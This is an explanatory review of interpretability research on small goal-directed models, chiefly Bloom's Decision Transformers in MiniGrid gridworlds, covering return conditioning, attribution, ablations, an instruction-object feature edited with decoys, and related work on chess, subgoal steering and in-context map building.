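The agent moves around a walled room and can turn left, turn right or move forward. Its target is a green goal square, always in the same corner, and blue balls move about the room at random. Walking into a ball or a wall ends the episode with a reward of −1, and running out of time earns 0. The documentation page for the task, the Farama Foundation's *Dynamic Obstacles*, gives the reward for reaching the goal square:

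$$\text{reward} = 1 - 0.9 \times \frac{\text{steps taken}}{\text{maximum steps}}$$

A return of exactly 1 is therefore impossible, and Bloom used 0.90 as the high requested return. The recorded episodes stop at 300 steps. If the reward formula used the same limit, a return of 0.90 means reaching the goal square in about 33 steps, and 0.5 means reaching it in about 167.

The recordings came from another agent trained on the task by reinforcement learning. Bloom saved its episodes throughout training, so they range from failures to quick successes. Bloom then trained Decision Transformers with zero to two layers, widths from 32 to 128, two or four heads, and one, three or nine time steps of context. The model that most reliably performed well had one layer, a width of 128, two heads and a single time step of context, so each action depends only on the requested return, the current view and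 the step number. Bloom also removed LayerNorm, the normalisation step in most transformers, to make the model easier to analyse.

### Three behaviours

The requested return changes which things the agent avoids:

| Requested return | Avoids walls | Avoids obstacles | Avoids the goal square |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.90 | Yes | Yes | No |

The behavior in each row matches the requested return. To earn 0, the agent must avoid obstacles, walls and the goal square for the whole episode. Colliding with either an obstacle or a wall earns −1, but the agent only walks into obstacles.

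Other requests work less well. Bloom ran 500 episodes for each requested return and plotted achieved against requested returns. The curve was S-shaped, whereas a well-calibrated model would give a straight line. The average achieved return was about right for requests of −1, 0 and close to 1. Returns between −1 and 0 never occur in the recordings, so errors there mean little. Low positive requests are a fairer test, and the model does badly on them, tending to earn closer to 0.8 when asked for 0.3.

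Bloom first attributed this to the random obstacles, which make it hard to arrive after an exact number of steps. A commenter objected that the delays should average out. Bloom agreed that they probably would with unlimited data, but suspected that the recordings contain too few episodes that reach the goal slowly, and that arriving at the wrong time adds little to the training loss. Whatever the reason, the return works more like a switch between three behaviours than like the adjustable level of skill that Chen and colleagues described.

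### From the return to the action

With a single time step, the model reads just a return token and an observation token, and only the attention heads can carry the return to the observation token, where the model predicts the action. Bloom applied attribution to the logit for "forward" minus the logit for "right". Leaving out constant terms, this difference is a plain sum:

$$\text{forward} - \text{right} = \Big[\, o + \sum_{h=0}^{1} \big(a_h\, r + (1-a_h)\, o\big) W_{OV}^h + \text{MLP} \,\Big] \cdot u$$

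Here *o* is the observation token's vector, *r* is the return token's vector, and *a_h* is the share of attention that head *h* gives to the return. The vector *u* is the final matrix's column for "forward" minus its column for "right". Each head reads only two tokens, so the observation gets the remaining share of attention, 1 − *a_h*.

The observation describes each tile in a 7 by 7 view with an object number, a colour number and a third number for doors, which this task does not have. For an agent facing an obstacle at a high requested return, Bloom's explanation has four steps:

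1. The return pushes towards "forward". The return token is the requested number times a learned vector, whose dot product with *u* is about 1.13.
2. Head 1 shifts its attention to the observation when something is ahead. Its score for the return changes by −0.244 for each unit of the object number ahead and by −0.217 for each unit of the colour number.
3. Reading the observation suppresses "forward". Through head 1, the square ahead contributes −0.864 times its object number plus 0.168 times its colour number to the logit for "forward".
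4. The MLP amplifies what the heads have written, which helps it outweigh the push towards "forward" that the observation usually gives by itself.

Step 1 is weak because the value 1.13 comes from the return vector before a head multiplies it by *W_OV*. That multiplication could shrink the push or reverse it. The relevant number is *rW_OV* · *u*, which Bloom does not report.

The effect in step 2 may also be smaller than it seems. For a requested return of 1, an obstacle ahead lowers the return's attention score by about 1.7 compared with an empty square. If head 1 would otherwise split its attention evenly, the return's share falls from 50% to about 16%. But attention scores are normally divided by the square root of the head's size, which is 8 for a head with 64 dimensions. If Bloom's weights don't include this division, the share falls only to about 45%.

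The same weights may explain why the agent stops avoiding obstacles when the requested number is −1. That number multiplies the return vector, so a negative value should reverse the effect in step 2. An obstacle ahead would then draw head 1's attention towards the return and away from the observation, which would weaken the suppression in step 3. This prediction follows from the arithmetic, but Bloom did not test it.

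### Arithmetic with arbitrary numbers

The object and colour numbers are only labels. In the list in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.core.constants*, a key is 5, a ball is 6 and a box is 7. But Bloom fed the numbers directly into a linear layer, which treats 6 as three times 2. For the square ahead, the direct path from the observation to the action, the term *o* · *u* in the sum, contributes

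$$0.27 \times \text{object number} - 0.742 \times \text{colour number}.$$

The table applies this formula to each kind of square, and the last column does the same with head 1's weights from step 3.

| Square ahead | Object number | Colour number | Direct path (forward minus right) | Through head 1 (forward only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 | −0.86 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 | −0.89 |
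| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.14 | −4.85 |
| Goal square | 8 | 1 | 1.42 | −6.74 |

The direct path strongly discourages moves into walls, mildly favours moves into the goal square and has almost no effect on moves into obstacles. Its effect is the same at every requested return, because the return affects the output only through the attention heads. This would explain why the agent avoids walls even when hitting one would earn the requested return of −1.

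Much of this pattern follows from the numbering. Suppose the weights on the two numbers are *p* and *q*. For the direct path to rate an obstacle below an empty square and the goal square above one, the weights must satisfy

$$6p + 2q < p \quad \text{and} \quad 8p + q > p, \qquad \text{so} \quad -7p < q < -2.5p.$$

The model's weights fall just inside this range, with *q* about −2.75 times *p*. For any weights in the range, a wall's value of 2*p* + 5*q* is less than −10.5*p*. A direct path that separates obstacles from the goal square in this way must therefore discourage walls much more than obstacles.

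The numbering also explains why early versions of the model avoided the goal square as well as obstacles. A simple way to suppress "forward" at an obstacle is to put a negative weight on the object number. The goal square is numbered 8 and an obstacle 6, so the same weight suppresses "forward" a third more at the goal square. Bloom fixed this by sampling the final steps of episodes more often during training, which probably worked because an agent enters the goal square only on the last step.

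Head 1 still has the same flaw in the finished model. Its weights for the square ahead suppress "forward" more at the goal square than at an obstacle, yet at a return of 0.90 the agent enters the goal square and avoids the obstacle. The direct path favours the goal square over an obstacle by 1.28, while head 1 favours the obstacle by 1.90 times its attention to the observation. These figures are not quite comparable, because one is for "forward" minus "right" and the other is for "forward" alone. Still, if head 1 attends mostly to the observation, the square ahead does not explain why the agent enters the goal square, so the explanation must lie in other parts of the view or the MLP. Bloom also found large weights on many other squares.

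One-hot encoding avoids the problem by giving each kind of object its own yes-or-no input. Bloom later reported that a better encoding gave mostly similar results that were a little easier to interpret. The follow-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* (2023), used one-hot inputs.

### What the ablations found

Bloom ablated each component in turn, mainly by substituting its average output, and found similar results with zeros. The write-up gives one example for each component:

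| Component removed | Requested return | Square ahead | Probability of "forward" before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | −1 | Goal square, from above | about 0 | 0.48 |
| Head 1 | 0.90 | Obstacle | about 0 | 0.90 |
| MLP | −1 | Goal square, from the left | about 0 | 0.88 |

One figure caption calls the object in the last example an obstacle, but the text says it is the goal square. The text must be right, since at −1 the model does not avoid obstacles.

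These large effects are the best evidence in the study. Head 1 is clearly needed in its example, because removing it sends the agent into an obstacle. The result for head 0 is less decisive, because the probability of "forward" rises only to 0.48, with 0.28 for "left" and 0.24 for "right". Removing head 0 also changes what the MLP adds, so some of the effect comes from the two components together.

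Bloom describes the obstacle circuit at the level of weights but gives no such account of how head 0 or the MLP leads the agent to avoid the goal square. The return at which head 1's behaviour begins is also unclear. The table of behaviours shows the agent avoiding obstacles at a return of 0, but in discussing the ablation Bloom says avoidance starts above roughly 0.2 to 0.3.

Bloom calls the findings "proof of concept" and does not consider them "rigorous evidence". The study used no activation patching, and the project's code page lists causal scrubbing as future work. Bloom also chose settings to make the model as interpretable as possible and kept training long after the loss had stopped improving. There were signs that the model performed well long before it became interpretable. Bloom and one commenter were both surprised that the behaviours separated so cleanly between components,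 and Bloom saw no strong reason to expect the same in larger models.

### Rules about the goal square, and a goal

Bloom summarises the model as a set of rules, each of which maps a requested return and a fact about the agent's view to an action. For example, the agent turns when there is an obstacle ahead and the requested return is 0.90. The ablations support a few of these rules, but it is much less clear that anything in the model represents the goal separately from them.

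Changing the requested return decides whether the agent enters the goal square, which makes the return vector the most obvious candidate for a goal representation, but the vector does not encode a location. The direct path favours entering the goal square at every requested return, and other components override it at 0 and −1. According to Bloom, head 0 helps the agent avoid the goal square at those returns but does not encourage it to enter at positive ones. A high requested return therefore seems mostly to stop the agent from avoiding the goal square, and there is no evidence that it makes the agent search for it.

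The observation token contains the goal square's location whenever the square is in view, but only because the input does. This would count as a goal representation only if the model used the location to steer from a distance. Bloom's main measure, the logit for "forward" minus the logit for "right", cannot show this, because the agent changes course by turning and the measure is a poor indicator of whether it turns left or right. Bloom chose the measure because the logits for "left" and "right" rise and fall together.

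The agent might not need to know where the goal square is. The model tends to move clockwise around the room, probably because the recorded agent succeeded that way and those episodes make up most of the recordings. Following the walls in one direction leads past every corner, including the one with the goal, so an agent could reach it by doing this, dodging obstacles and entering the green goal square when it appears ahead.

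Head 0 matters when the agent faces the goal square from above, and the MLP matters when it comes from the left. This is also weak evidence against a single internal signal for "goal ahead", because a component that uses such a signal should work from either side. The two components may be responding partly to walls, since the agent has a wall on its left when it comes from above and on its right when it comes from the left. Bloom notes that the square's fixed corner and constant colour give the model many ways to recognise it, which makes it harder to identify why the model acts as it does.

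The agent still looks goal-directed when it reaches the square. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that calling a system goal-directed indicates only how well a formal model fits it. A commenter on the essay *On Goal-Models* noted in February 2026 that a Decision Transformer can act as a decent agent without containing a reward function. Stronger evidence is possible in other networks. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes activations that carry a plan in a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Changing the weights so that these activations travelled farther let the network solve a level.

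The model may need no such activity because its target is fixed. The maze solvers get a new target with every maze, so something in their activations has to change with it. In the obstacle task the goal square never moves, so training can build the route to it into the weights. Bloom planned to move the goal square and change its colour in later tasks. In the existing model, a researcher could edit the observation so that the green square appears on the agent's left in one run and on its right in another, with everything else the same. If the agent turned towards the square each time at a return of 0.90, patching the observation token's vector between the two runs could show which components use the square's location.

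## A Decision Transformer told its goal by an object seen once

The target of Bloom's next Decision Transformer, MemoryDT, changes between episodes, so the model could not rely on one fixed route. In MiniGrid's memory task, the agent starts at one end of a corridor with a key or a ball just to its left. The far end has a key on one side and a ball on the other. The agent earns a reward for walking to the object that matches the one at the start, and nothing for walking to the other object or running out of time. On the direct route, the agent sees the object at the start, called the instruction object, only in its first view.

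The post *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* (Bloom, 2023) describes how the model behaves. A second post, *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (Bloom and Bailey, 2023), finds a direction that encodes the instruction object and edits it.

### Two facts decide one turn

On the direct route, the agent moves forward four times, reaches a wall and turns left or right. Only two things vary between episodes, and together they determine the correct turn:

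| Instruction object | Object on the left at the end | Object on the right at the end | Correct turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Key | Ball | Left |
| Key | Ball | Key | Right |
| Ball | Key | Ball | Right |
| Ball | Ball | Key | Left |

This pattern is an exclusive or (XOR) because changing either the instruction object or the layout reverses the correct turn. Knowing only one of them does not help predict the correct turn.

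The agent can see both the instruction object and the layout from its starting position, but a linear readout of that view can't produce the answer. Suppose the readout adds a score *a* for the instruction object to a score *b* for the layout, and turns left when the total is positive and right when it is negative. The totals for the two left-turn cases add up to *a*₍key₎ + *a*₍ball₎ + *b*₁ + *b*₂, where *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the scores for the two layouts. The totals for the two right-turn cases add up to the same amount. No choice of scores works, because this amount would have to be both positive and negative. Some nonlinear part of the model has to combine the instruction object with the layout.

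### One agent at two temperatures

Bloom first trained a recurrent network by reinforcement learning until it solved the task reliably, then recorded 24,000 of its episodes, a third at a sampling temperature of 1 and the rest at 5. The temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a high value makes the probabilities more even. If the agent gave one of its seven actions a probability of 99% at temperature 1 and split the rest evenly, it would choose that action only 37% of the time at temperature 5. The high-temperature episodes therefore include failures and some recoveries from mistakes.

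MemoryDT learned to predict the actions in these recordings. It has three layers, a residual stream of width 256, eight attention heads per layer and a context of nine time steps. Bloom calls it an "agent simulator", by analogy with the view of language models as simulators. On this account, MemoryDT has learned to imitate one goal-directed agent in two conditions, and the requested return is a clue to which condition to imitate.

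The return is a stronger clue to the temperature when the recorded agent fails than when it succeeds. Suppose the agent succeeded in 99% of episodes at temperature 1 and 50% at temperature 5, with equally many episodes at each. A return of 0 would then come from temperature 5 about 98% of the time, while a success would come from temperature 1 only about 66% of the time.

### Going to the match, or to the other object

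With a requested return of 0.90, MemoryDT walks to the end of the corridor, turns towards the matching object and steps forward. With a requested return of 0, its most probable actions take it to the other object. Its action probabilities are also more spread out with a return of 0, especially away from the direct route, and useless actions such as "drop" and "done" get some of the probability.

The spread-out probabilities fit the simulator account because they resemble the agent at temperature 5, but the consistent choice of the wrong object fits it less well. The recorded agent made wrong turns by chance at a high temperature, and neither version of it seems to have sought out the wrong object. But an agent that turns at random and then steps forward fails only when it has turned the wrong way. Imitating only the failures therefore produces a preference for the wrong object even if the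 recorded agent had none, as the formula for return conditioning predicts.

Bloom also overrode the model's moves from a keyboard and found that the model makes its decision in a single step. Once the agent has turned, the model goes forward even if it had preferred the other turn. When the requested return is high, this is a mistake, because the agent never stepped forward while facing the wrong object in a successful training episode. An agent that kept track of the object it was heading for would turn around. This is some of the best evidence in either post against a persistent goal, though it is informal and doesn't include success rates.

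The one exception to this routine occurs when the instruction object is a key, the key at the end is on the left, and the requested return is about 0.9. The model then doesn't clearly favour either turn. If it takes its most probable action at each step, it turns right twice, which brings the instruction object back into view at the other end of the corridor. It then turns right again to face the key and collects the reward. With a requested return of 0 in the same situation, it turns right towards the ball 88% of the time. Bloom takes this to mean that the model "knows" which turn loses, and finds it puzzling that it doesn't clearly favour the winning turn when the requested return is high.

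### A direction shared by keys in different places

Each view covers 7 by 7 tiles, with 20 yes-or-no entries per tile for objects, colours and states. Every entry has its own learned vector *f*, and the observation token is the sum of the vectors for the entries that are true:

$$O_t = \sum_{i,j,c} I_t(i,j,c)\, f_{i,j,c}$$

Here *I_t* is 1 if entry *c* is true at tile (*i*, *j*) and 0 otherwise. Unlike in the maze examples, the coordinates give the column before the row. The agent is always at (3,6), in the middle of the bottom row. A key at (2,6) and a key at (4,2) are separate inputs, and the encoding does not mark them as the same kind of object.

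After training, keys at (2,6), (0,5) and (4,2) had similar vectors, and a ball's vector often pointed roughly opposite to that of a key at the same tile. Bloom and Bailey checked where the agent could be standing when an object appears at each of these three tiles, and found that the instruction object can appear at all of them. It appears at (2,6) from the start, at (0,5) after an early turn, and at (4,2) when the agent looks back from the end of the corridor.

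Bloom and Bailey then applied principal component analysis to these vectors. This method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variance. The first component separated keys from balls at every position and explained about 60% of the variance, and the first two together explained 85%. They call the first component the instruction feature.

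Some of that 60% would appear even if the vectors for different positions had nothing in common. Bloom and Bailey count six vectors, which would be a key and a ball at each of three positions. If each ball's vector were exactly opposite to its key's, the six would vary in only three dimensions, so the first component would explain at least 33% of the variance. If the vectors were also equal in length, 60% would correspond to a cosine similarity of about 0.4 between keys at different positions. The vectors do share a direction across positions, but a good part of each is specific to its position.

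The second component is harder to interpret. It separates the starting view from the look-back view, but with opposite signs for keys and balls. Bloom and Bailey suspect that the method misses a meaningful direction because it forces its components into right angles with each other.

One component encodes the layout of the two end objects as seen from the start, and another encodes it as seen from the end of the corridor, with no comparable direction shared between the two views. Bloom and Bailey did not intervene on either component, so the causal evidence covers only the instruction object.

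### Decoys and direct edits

To test the instruction feature, Bloom and Bailey edited the first view of an episode and measured the model's preference four steps later, at the turn. They scored each edit against a real swap of the instruction object:

$$\text{restored} = \frac{D_{\text{edited}} - D_{\text{original}}}{D_{\text{swapped}} - D_{\text{original}}}$$

*D* is the logit for "left" minus the logit for "right". A score of 0 means the edit did nothing, and a score of 1 means it worked as well as replacing the key with a ball.

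Their main edit leaves the real object where it is and adds decoys. For example, when the instruction object is a key at (2,6), they add the vectors for a ball at (0,5) and a ball at (4,2), a combination that never occurs in training. If a key contributes +1 to the feature and each ball −1, the total changes from +1 to −1, as it would if a ball replaced the key.

They ran this test for both instruction objects, both layouts, and requested returns of 0 and 0.892, the most an optimal agent can earn. The two decoys usually restored between 0.80 and 0.90 of the effect of a swap, and at most 0.92. They fell short because together they moved the feature less than a real swap did.

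The effects of single decoys were less predictable. Each decoy should restore about half of the effect, and this happened in roughly half of the cases. In some of the others, a single decoy had almost no effect. In one case at a return of 0, a key at (0,5) alone had 0.43 of the effect of both decoys, but a key at (4,2) alone had only 0.03.

Bloom and Bailey also edited the feature directly, by moving the first observation token along its direction without adding any objects. The model's preference varied with the feature's strength in much the same way as it had with the decoys. Bloom and Bailey conclude that the feature entirely explains the decoys' effect. The similar curves make this plausible, but a decoy also carries a part that is specific to its tile, and the uneven results for single decoys suggest that this part may matter. Removing the feature's direction from the decoys before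 adding them would test this. If the remainder had no effect on the turn, the conclusion would hold.

The decoys also worked on a second model, MemoryDT-GatedMLP, where the pair sometimes had more effect than a real swap. This is weaker support for a shared direction than it may seem, because both models learned from the same recordings, in which a ball at (4,2) normally means the agent has looked back and seen a ball as the instruction object. The same decoys could mislead any model that had learned this, including one with a separate detector for each tile.

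### The layout that resists the edit

Reversing the feature usually reversed the turn, but it did not at a return of 0.892 in the layout that Bloom and Bailey label "Key-Ball". If the left object comes first in the label, this is the layout in which MemoryDT sometimes looks back.

Figures from Bloom's earlier post support this reading. In the look-back case, with a key as the instruction object, the difference between the left and right logits was only −0.066. Changing the instruction object to a ball moved the difference to −8.275, a strong preference for right. (Bloom labels the return in this comparison as 0, but the numbers match the behaviour described elsewhere in the post only if it was 0.90.) Editing the feature from "ball" to "key" in this layout would therefore remove the preference for turning right without creating one for turning left.

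The difference between the two logits probably hides part of the agent's behavior, because in this layout a right turn can start either a walk to the ball or a look back, and the difference is the same for both. A full rollout after the edit would distinguish them. If the agent looked back, the rollout would also show how it responds to seeing the real instruction object, which contradicts its edited first view.

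Bloom and Bailey conclude that MemoryDT only approximates the XOR rule. As the feature changes, the model's preference sometimes switches abruptly and sometimes changes almost in proportion, so the model may use different mechanisms for different layouts and returns.

### What the model saw and where it is heading

All of these edits change the input to the first layer. Changing the observation token from "key" to "ball" is nearly the same as putting a ball in the room. Any model that uses the instruction object would respond to this change, including a lookup table with one row for each combination of instruction object, layout and return. The edits show that the model's choice depends on the instruction feature, but not whether anything deeper in the model represents a goal.

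The effect of the requested return is a more direct reason not to call the feature a goal representation. When the agent sees a key at the start, it goes to the key if the requested return is 0.892 and to the ball if it is 0, but the feature has the same value in both cases. The feature encodes which object the agent saw, so it belongs to the environment representation. The agent's target depends on both the feature and the requested return.

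The instruction object, the return and the layout together determine the turn, and changing any one of them should reverse it. The model might first combine the instruction object with the return to get "head for the ball", then use the layout to find the ball. Or it might combine the instruction object with the layout to get "the match is on the right", then use the return to determine whether to approach or avoid it. A layer of neurons could also handle all eight combinations at once, with no intermediate step. Only the first method involves a representation of the object that the agent is heading for.

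Activation patching could distinguish these possibilities. Suppose that in one episode the instruction object is a ball, the ball is on the right at the end, the return is 0.892, and the agent turns right. A researcher could copy an activation from this episode into two others that also start with a ball. One reverses only the layout, and the other changes only the return, to 0. Without the patch, the agent should turn left in both.

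| What the copied activation encodes | Turn with the reverse layout | Turn with a return of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction object is a ball | Left | Left |
| The agent is heading for the ball | Left | Right |
| The match is on the right | Right | Left |
| The next move is a right turn | Right | Right |

Bloom's early patching results suggest where to try this. Information about the instruction object moves almost immediately from the first observation token to the last one, where the model predicts its action. When Bloom compared returns of 0 and 0.90, patching the middle layer's MLP restored 0.87 of the difference in preference, while patching the last layer's MLP restored none. Bloom found the last-layer result odd and said it might have come from a mistake. Comparing returns required changing every return token at once.

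Bloom and Bailey did not explain how the model combines the return with the instruction object. They left this for future work, along with why the edit fails in one layout, and mentioned unpublished signs that the model sorts returns into a few discrete ranges. In a comment on the second post, Bloom acknowledged that the study treats the model's circuits as a black box. No later analysis of MemoryDT seems to have examined those circuits.

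### Later work on requests and on inner edits

Researchers have since mostly tried to make Decision Transformers follow requested returns more closely. Tanaka and colleagues changed the architecture and Yang and Zhang changed the training, but neither group traced how a return combines with an instruction. Wang and colleagues' design would make that easier to study, because the return enters only after the transformer has processed the observations and actions. A memory-task model built this way would have to compute which side the match is on before the return could have any effect.

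The choice of the wrong object has a close parallel in chess. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a transformer that predicts the moves of human players at a requested skill rating. They selected positions where the model blunders at low ratings but finds the best move at high ones. Linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, averaged about 96% accuracy. Their accuracy hardly changed across the eleven rating levels, so the request for weak play changed the move but left this information in place.

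Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, separately for each concept, and raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%. A retrained final layer is in effect a linear probe for the best move, so this result shows that the information is present but doesn't show that the original model was close to using it. Amplifying features from a sparse autoencoder, which is a better causal test, raised the share to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for randomly chosen features.

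A weak chess player can blunder without noticing the threat, but an agent can reliably go to the wrong object only if it uses information about which object is right. Changing the instruction feature at a return of 0 changes which object MemoryDT chooses, which confirms that it uses this information.

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) made an edit deeper inside a gridworld model. They trained a transformer to predict the actions of agents that visit coloured locations in a set order, using recordings without rewards or goal labels. Linear probes could still decode the current subgoal, with more confidence as an episode went on, and decoding remained strong from the middle layers to the last.

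For each subgoal *g*, the researchers then trained a matrix *U* that changes the residual stream *e* at one layer while the model's own weights stay fixed:

$$e \leftarrow e + U^{(g)} e$$

Switching these matrices on in the right order made the model complete longer sequences of subgoals, in orders it had never seen, with a high success rate. The edits worked best near the middle of the model, even though probes could still decode the subgoal at the end of the model. This is probably because the later layers turn a subgoal into individual moves, so an edit after them comes too late to change those moves.

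This is much closer to editing a goal than changing the first view in MemoryDT is, because one matrix guides many moves past walls whose positions vary. But Kobayashi and colleagues trained the matrices on labelled subgoals, using recordings of more competent agents than those the model had learned from. A matrix might therefore give the later layers a signal they can follow but that differs from the one the model produces by itself. Copying the model's activations from an episode with one subgoal into an episode with another, without further training, would test whether the model already uses such a signal.

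## Transformers that infer the goal from experience

In *From Memories to Maps*, Ching Fang and Kanaka Rajan study a transformer that receives a record of moves and rewards from an unfamiliar environment and must choose the best next move. The maze solvers were given their target in the prompt, and MemoryDT was shown an object that indicated where to go. This model gets neither, so it has to infer from the record where the reward was and how to get back to it.

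### Learning to act from a record

A model does in-context reinforcement learning when it adapts to a new task by reading a record of experience in that task, without changing its weights. Two training methods are common. Algorithm Distillation trains a transformer to continue the learning histories of another algorithm, so that it imitates the improvement from one episode to the next. Decision pretraining, which Fang and Rajan used, trains the transformer to predict the correct action directly.

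Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, introduced decision pretraining. For each training example, a program picks a task, generates a record *D* of interactions with it, picks a query state *s* and looks up the best action *a\** there. The transformer *M* learns to predict that action from every partial record *D_j*, which contains the first *j* interactions:

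$$\min_M \; \mathbb{E} \sum_j -\log M(a^* \mid s, D_j)$$

This model learns from the best policy for the task rather than by imitating recorded episodes, as a Decision Transformer does, so the record can consist of random moves. The researcher therefore needs the best action for every training task, which is easy to compute in a small grid.

With unlimited data and a large enough model, the best prediction averages over the goals that the record leaves open:

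$$M(a \mid s, D) = \sum_g P(g \mid D)\; \pi^*_g(a \mid s)$$

Here *P*(*g* | *D*) is the probability that the goal is *g* given the record *D*, and *π\*_g* is the best policy for that goal. Suppose an agent stands at (2,2) in an open grid with one reward, and it has visited every cell except (0,2), (3,2) and (4,2). If the reward is equally likely to be in each of these three cells, the ideal model moves down with probability 2/3 and up with probability 1/3. Once the agent finds the reward, that cell has probability 1 and the ideal model heads for it.

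Lee and colleagues prove that, under such ideal conditions, their model performs posterior sampling, which means drawing one possible task in proportion to its probability and acting as if that task were the real one. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested this on trained models in bandit tasks, where an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. A posterior sampler's action probabilities should stay the same when the record is reordered or changed in other ways that preserve the relevant totals. The trained models' probabilities changed, even when the models earned about as much reward as a real posterior sampler. Variants that also predicted rewards failed a second test, which requires a model's current prediction to equal the average of its predictions after it has simulated further data.

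The formula therefore describes what training encourages but is a poor guide to what a trained model computes.

### New codes in every environment

Fang and Rajan trained a three-layer transformer on tasks based on experiments with rodents. The tasks used two kinds of environment, a 5 by 5 grid and a tree maze with 127 states, the number in a binary tree with seven levels.

Each cell of a grid has a code, a vector that stands for what the agent senses there. Every new grid has new random codes, so the model can't memorise that a certain code means the top left corner. But nearby cells tend to have similar codes, so the model can guess that two cells are close without having seen a move between them.

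Once the record contained a single reward, the model earned close to the maximum return. When a shortcut to the reward was available, the model took it in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% by chance. A model that only replayed a recorded route would not find shortcuts, so this one must combine separate parts of the record.

In an open grid, a model that always computed the correct direction to the reward would take nearly every shortcut. Over a six-move route, a 60% success rate corresponds to about 92% accuracy per move, if errors are independent. Since the model misses some shortcuts, the strategy described below is either somewhat inaccurate or not the only one it uses.

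### Steering by an angle

According to Fang and Rajan, the model solves a grid by first building a map, assigning a position to each cell in the record. It then computes the angle from the current cell to the goal and moves in that direction.

With rows counted downwards, as in the maze examples, the angle is

$$\theta = \text{atan2}(\text{row}_{\text{now}} - \text{row}_{\text{goal}},\; \text{column}_{\text{goal}} - \text{column}_{\text{now}}),$$

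so that 0° points right and 90° points up. Suppose the agent is at (3,1) and the record shows a reward at (1,4). The goal is two rows up and three columns to the right, which gives an angle of about 34°. Right is the closest of the four moves. The rest of the path might be:

| Current cell | Rows up to the goal | Columns right to the goal | Angle | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,1) | 2 | 3 | 34° | Right |
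| (3,2) | 2 | 2 | 45° | Up (right is equally good) |
| (2,2) | 1 | 2 | 27° | Right |
| (2,3) | 1 | 1 | 45° | Right (up is equally good) |
| (2,4) | 1 | 0 | 90° | Up, to the goal |

Five moves is the minimum, and the agent doesn't need a record of earlier trips along this route. But the method depends on the grid being open. In the 3 by 3 example maze, the target (2,0) is directly below the start (1,0), but a wall separates them, so the angle points into the wall and the correct first move is up.

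Three kinds of evidence support this account. By layer 2, Fang and Rajan could decode a cell's position with an error below 1, compared with a straight-line error of about 1.9 cells for always guessing the central cell. They could also decode the angle to the goal. Performance fell when they prevented layer 2 from attending to tokens near the current cell or the goal, but blocking the states in between gave no sign that the model was tracing a path through them.

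The position result is the better supported of the two decoding results, because the codes are new in each grid and the model has to construct the positions from the record. Fang and Rajan also found that the model aligns its representations across environments with different codes. Later layers can then apply the same calculation in every grid, as they would with ordinary coordinates.

Decoding the angle is weaker evidence because the angle is closely related to the next move. If a model always takes the move closest to the goal's direction, knowing the move fixes the angle to within 45°, and guessing the middle of that range would be wrong by about 22° on average. An accurate enough readout could beat this baseline, but it wouldn't show that the model computes the angle before the move.

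The blocking experiments provide causal evidence, but their results also fit other strategies, because any method of reaching the reward must use information about where the agent is and where the reward was. The lack of dependence on the cells in between is more informative, since it counts against a search that visits them one by one. It doesn't rule out such a search, though, because layer 1 may already have copied information about those cells into the tokens near the two ends.

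### Why this model formed a map

Other studies suggest that training a model to reach goals often fails to produce a map. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers with the GPT-2 small architecture on 4 by 4 grids whose cells were given new two-letter names each time. One model learned to predict random walks. Two others learned to produce the shortest path between two named cells after reading a walk through the grid.

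The random-walk model formed a map. By layer 8, a linear readout predicted a cell's coordinates with an *R*² of about 0.93. The researchers also had the model complete loops of 4 to 12 moves while they erased the activations at all past direction tokens, such as "NORTH", at the input to one layer at a time. Accuracy was near zero when they erased the activations in the early layers and 100% from layer 8 onwards, so by then the model no longer depended on the list of directions. In the shortest-path models, accuracy recovered only gradually across the layers, and the researchers conclude that these models continue to compute their position from the directions.

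The random-walk model's strategy also changed as its record of steps grew. After two or three steps, it predicted a valid next step every time, with a strong bias toward reversing the last move, which is always possible. Accuracy dropped to 71% at around 11 steps, then rose above 96% beyond 30 steps as the bias disappeared. Baumgartner and colleagues interpret the dip as a switch from a simple rule to a map that needs more experience to become useful. If so, a single accuracy figure for such a model would combine results from two methods.

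*Building Spatial World Models from Sparse Transitional Episodic Memories* (He, Daigle and Bashivan, 2025) reports a similar contrast. Its model receives single moves in no particular order and learns to fill in a missing part of another move. Distances along paths in the model's activations closely matched distances in the environment (*R*² = 0.89). An agent trained by reinforcement learning to navigate the same environments showed no comparable map.

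Fang and Rajan's model is an exception, because all its training labels concern reaching a reward. Its exploratory records can't be the whole explanation, since one of Baumgartner's shortest-path models also took random walks as input. But that model was first trained on walks that visit every cell exactly once, and it seems to have kept the method it learned from them. The correlated codes in Fang and Rajan's grids may also have made a map easier to learn. Training the same three-layer model with unrelated codes would show how much the correlation matters.

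### The edit that is missing, and a model that has it

Fang and Rajan did not insert a false goal angle in any of their experiments. If the angle guides the model, changing it from "right" to "up" without changing the agent's position or the recorded reward should send the agent up. No later study seems to have tried this on their model.

Beckmann and colleagues did the equivalent experiment on TaxiGPT, whose destination is stated in the prompt. They sorted rides into 16 groups by the direction of the destination and averaged the residual stream within each group, after removing each intersection's own average. They combined the averages *μ_b* into two axes,

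$$v_{\cos} = \sum_b \cos(\theta_b)\,\mu_b, \qquad v_{\sin} = \sum_b \sin(\theta_b)\,\mu_b,$$

where *θ_b* is the direction at the centre of group *b*. The position of an activation in the plane of these axes gives a direction, like a needle on a dial, and the researchers call the plane a goal compass. On new rides its median error was 18.1°.

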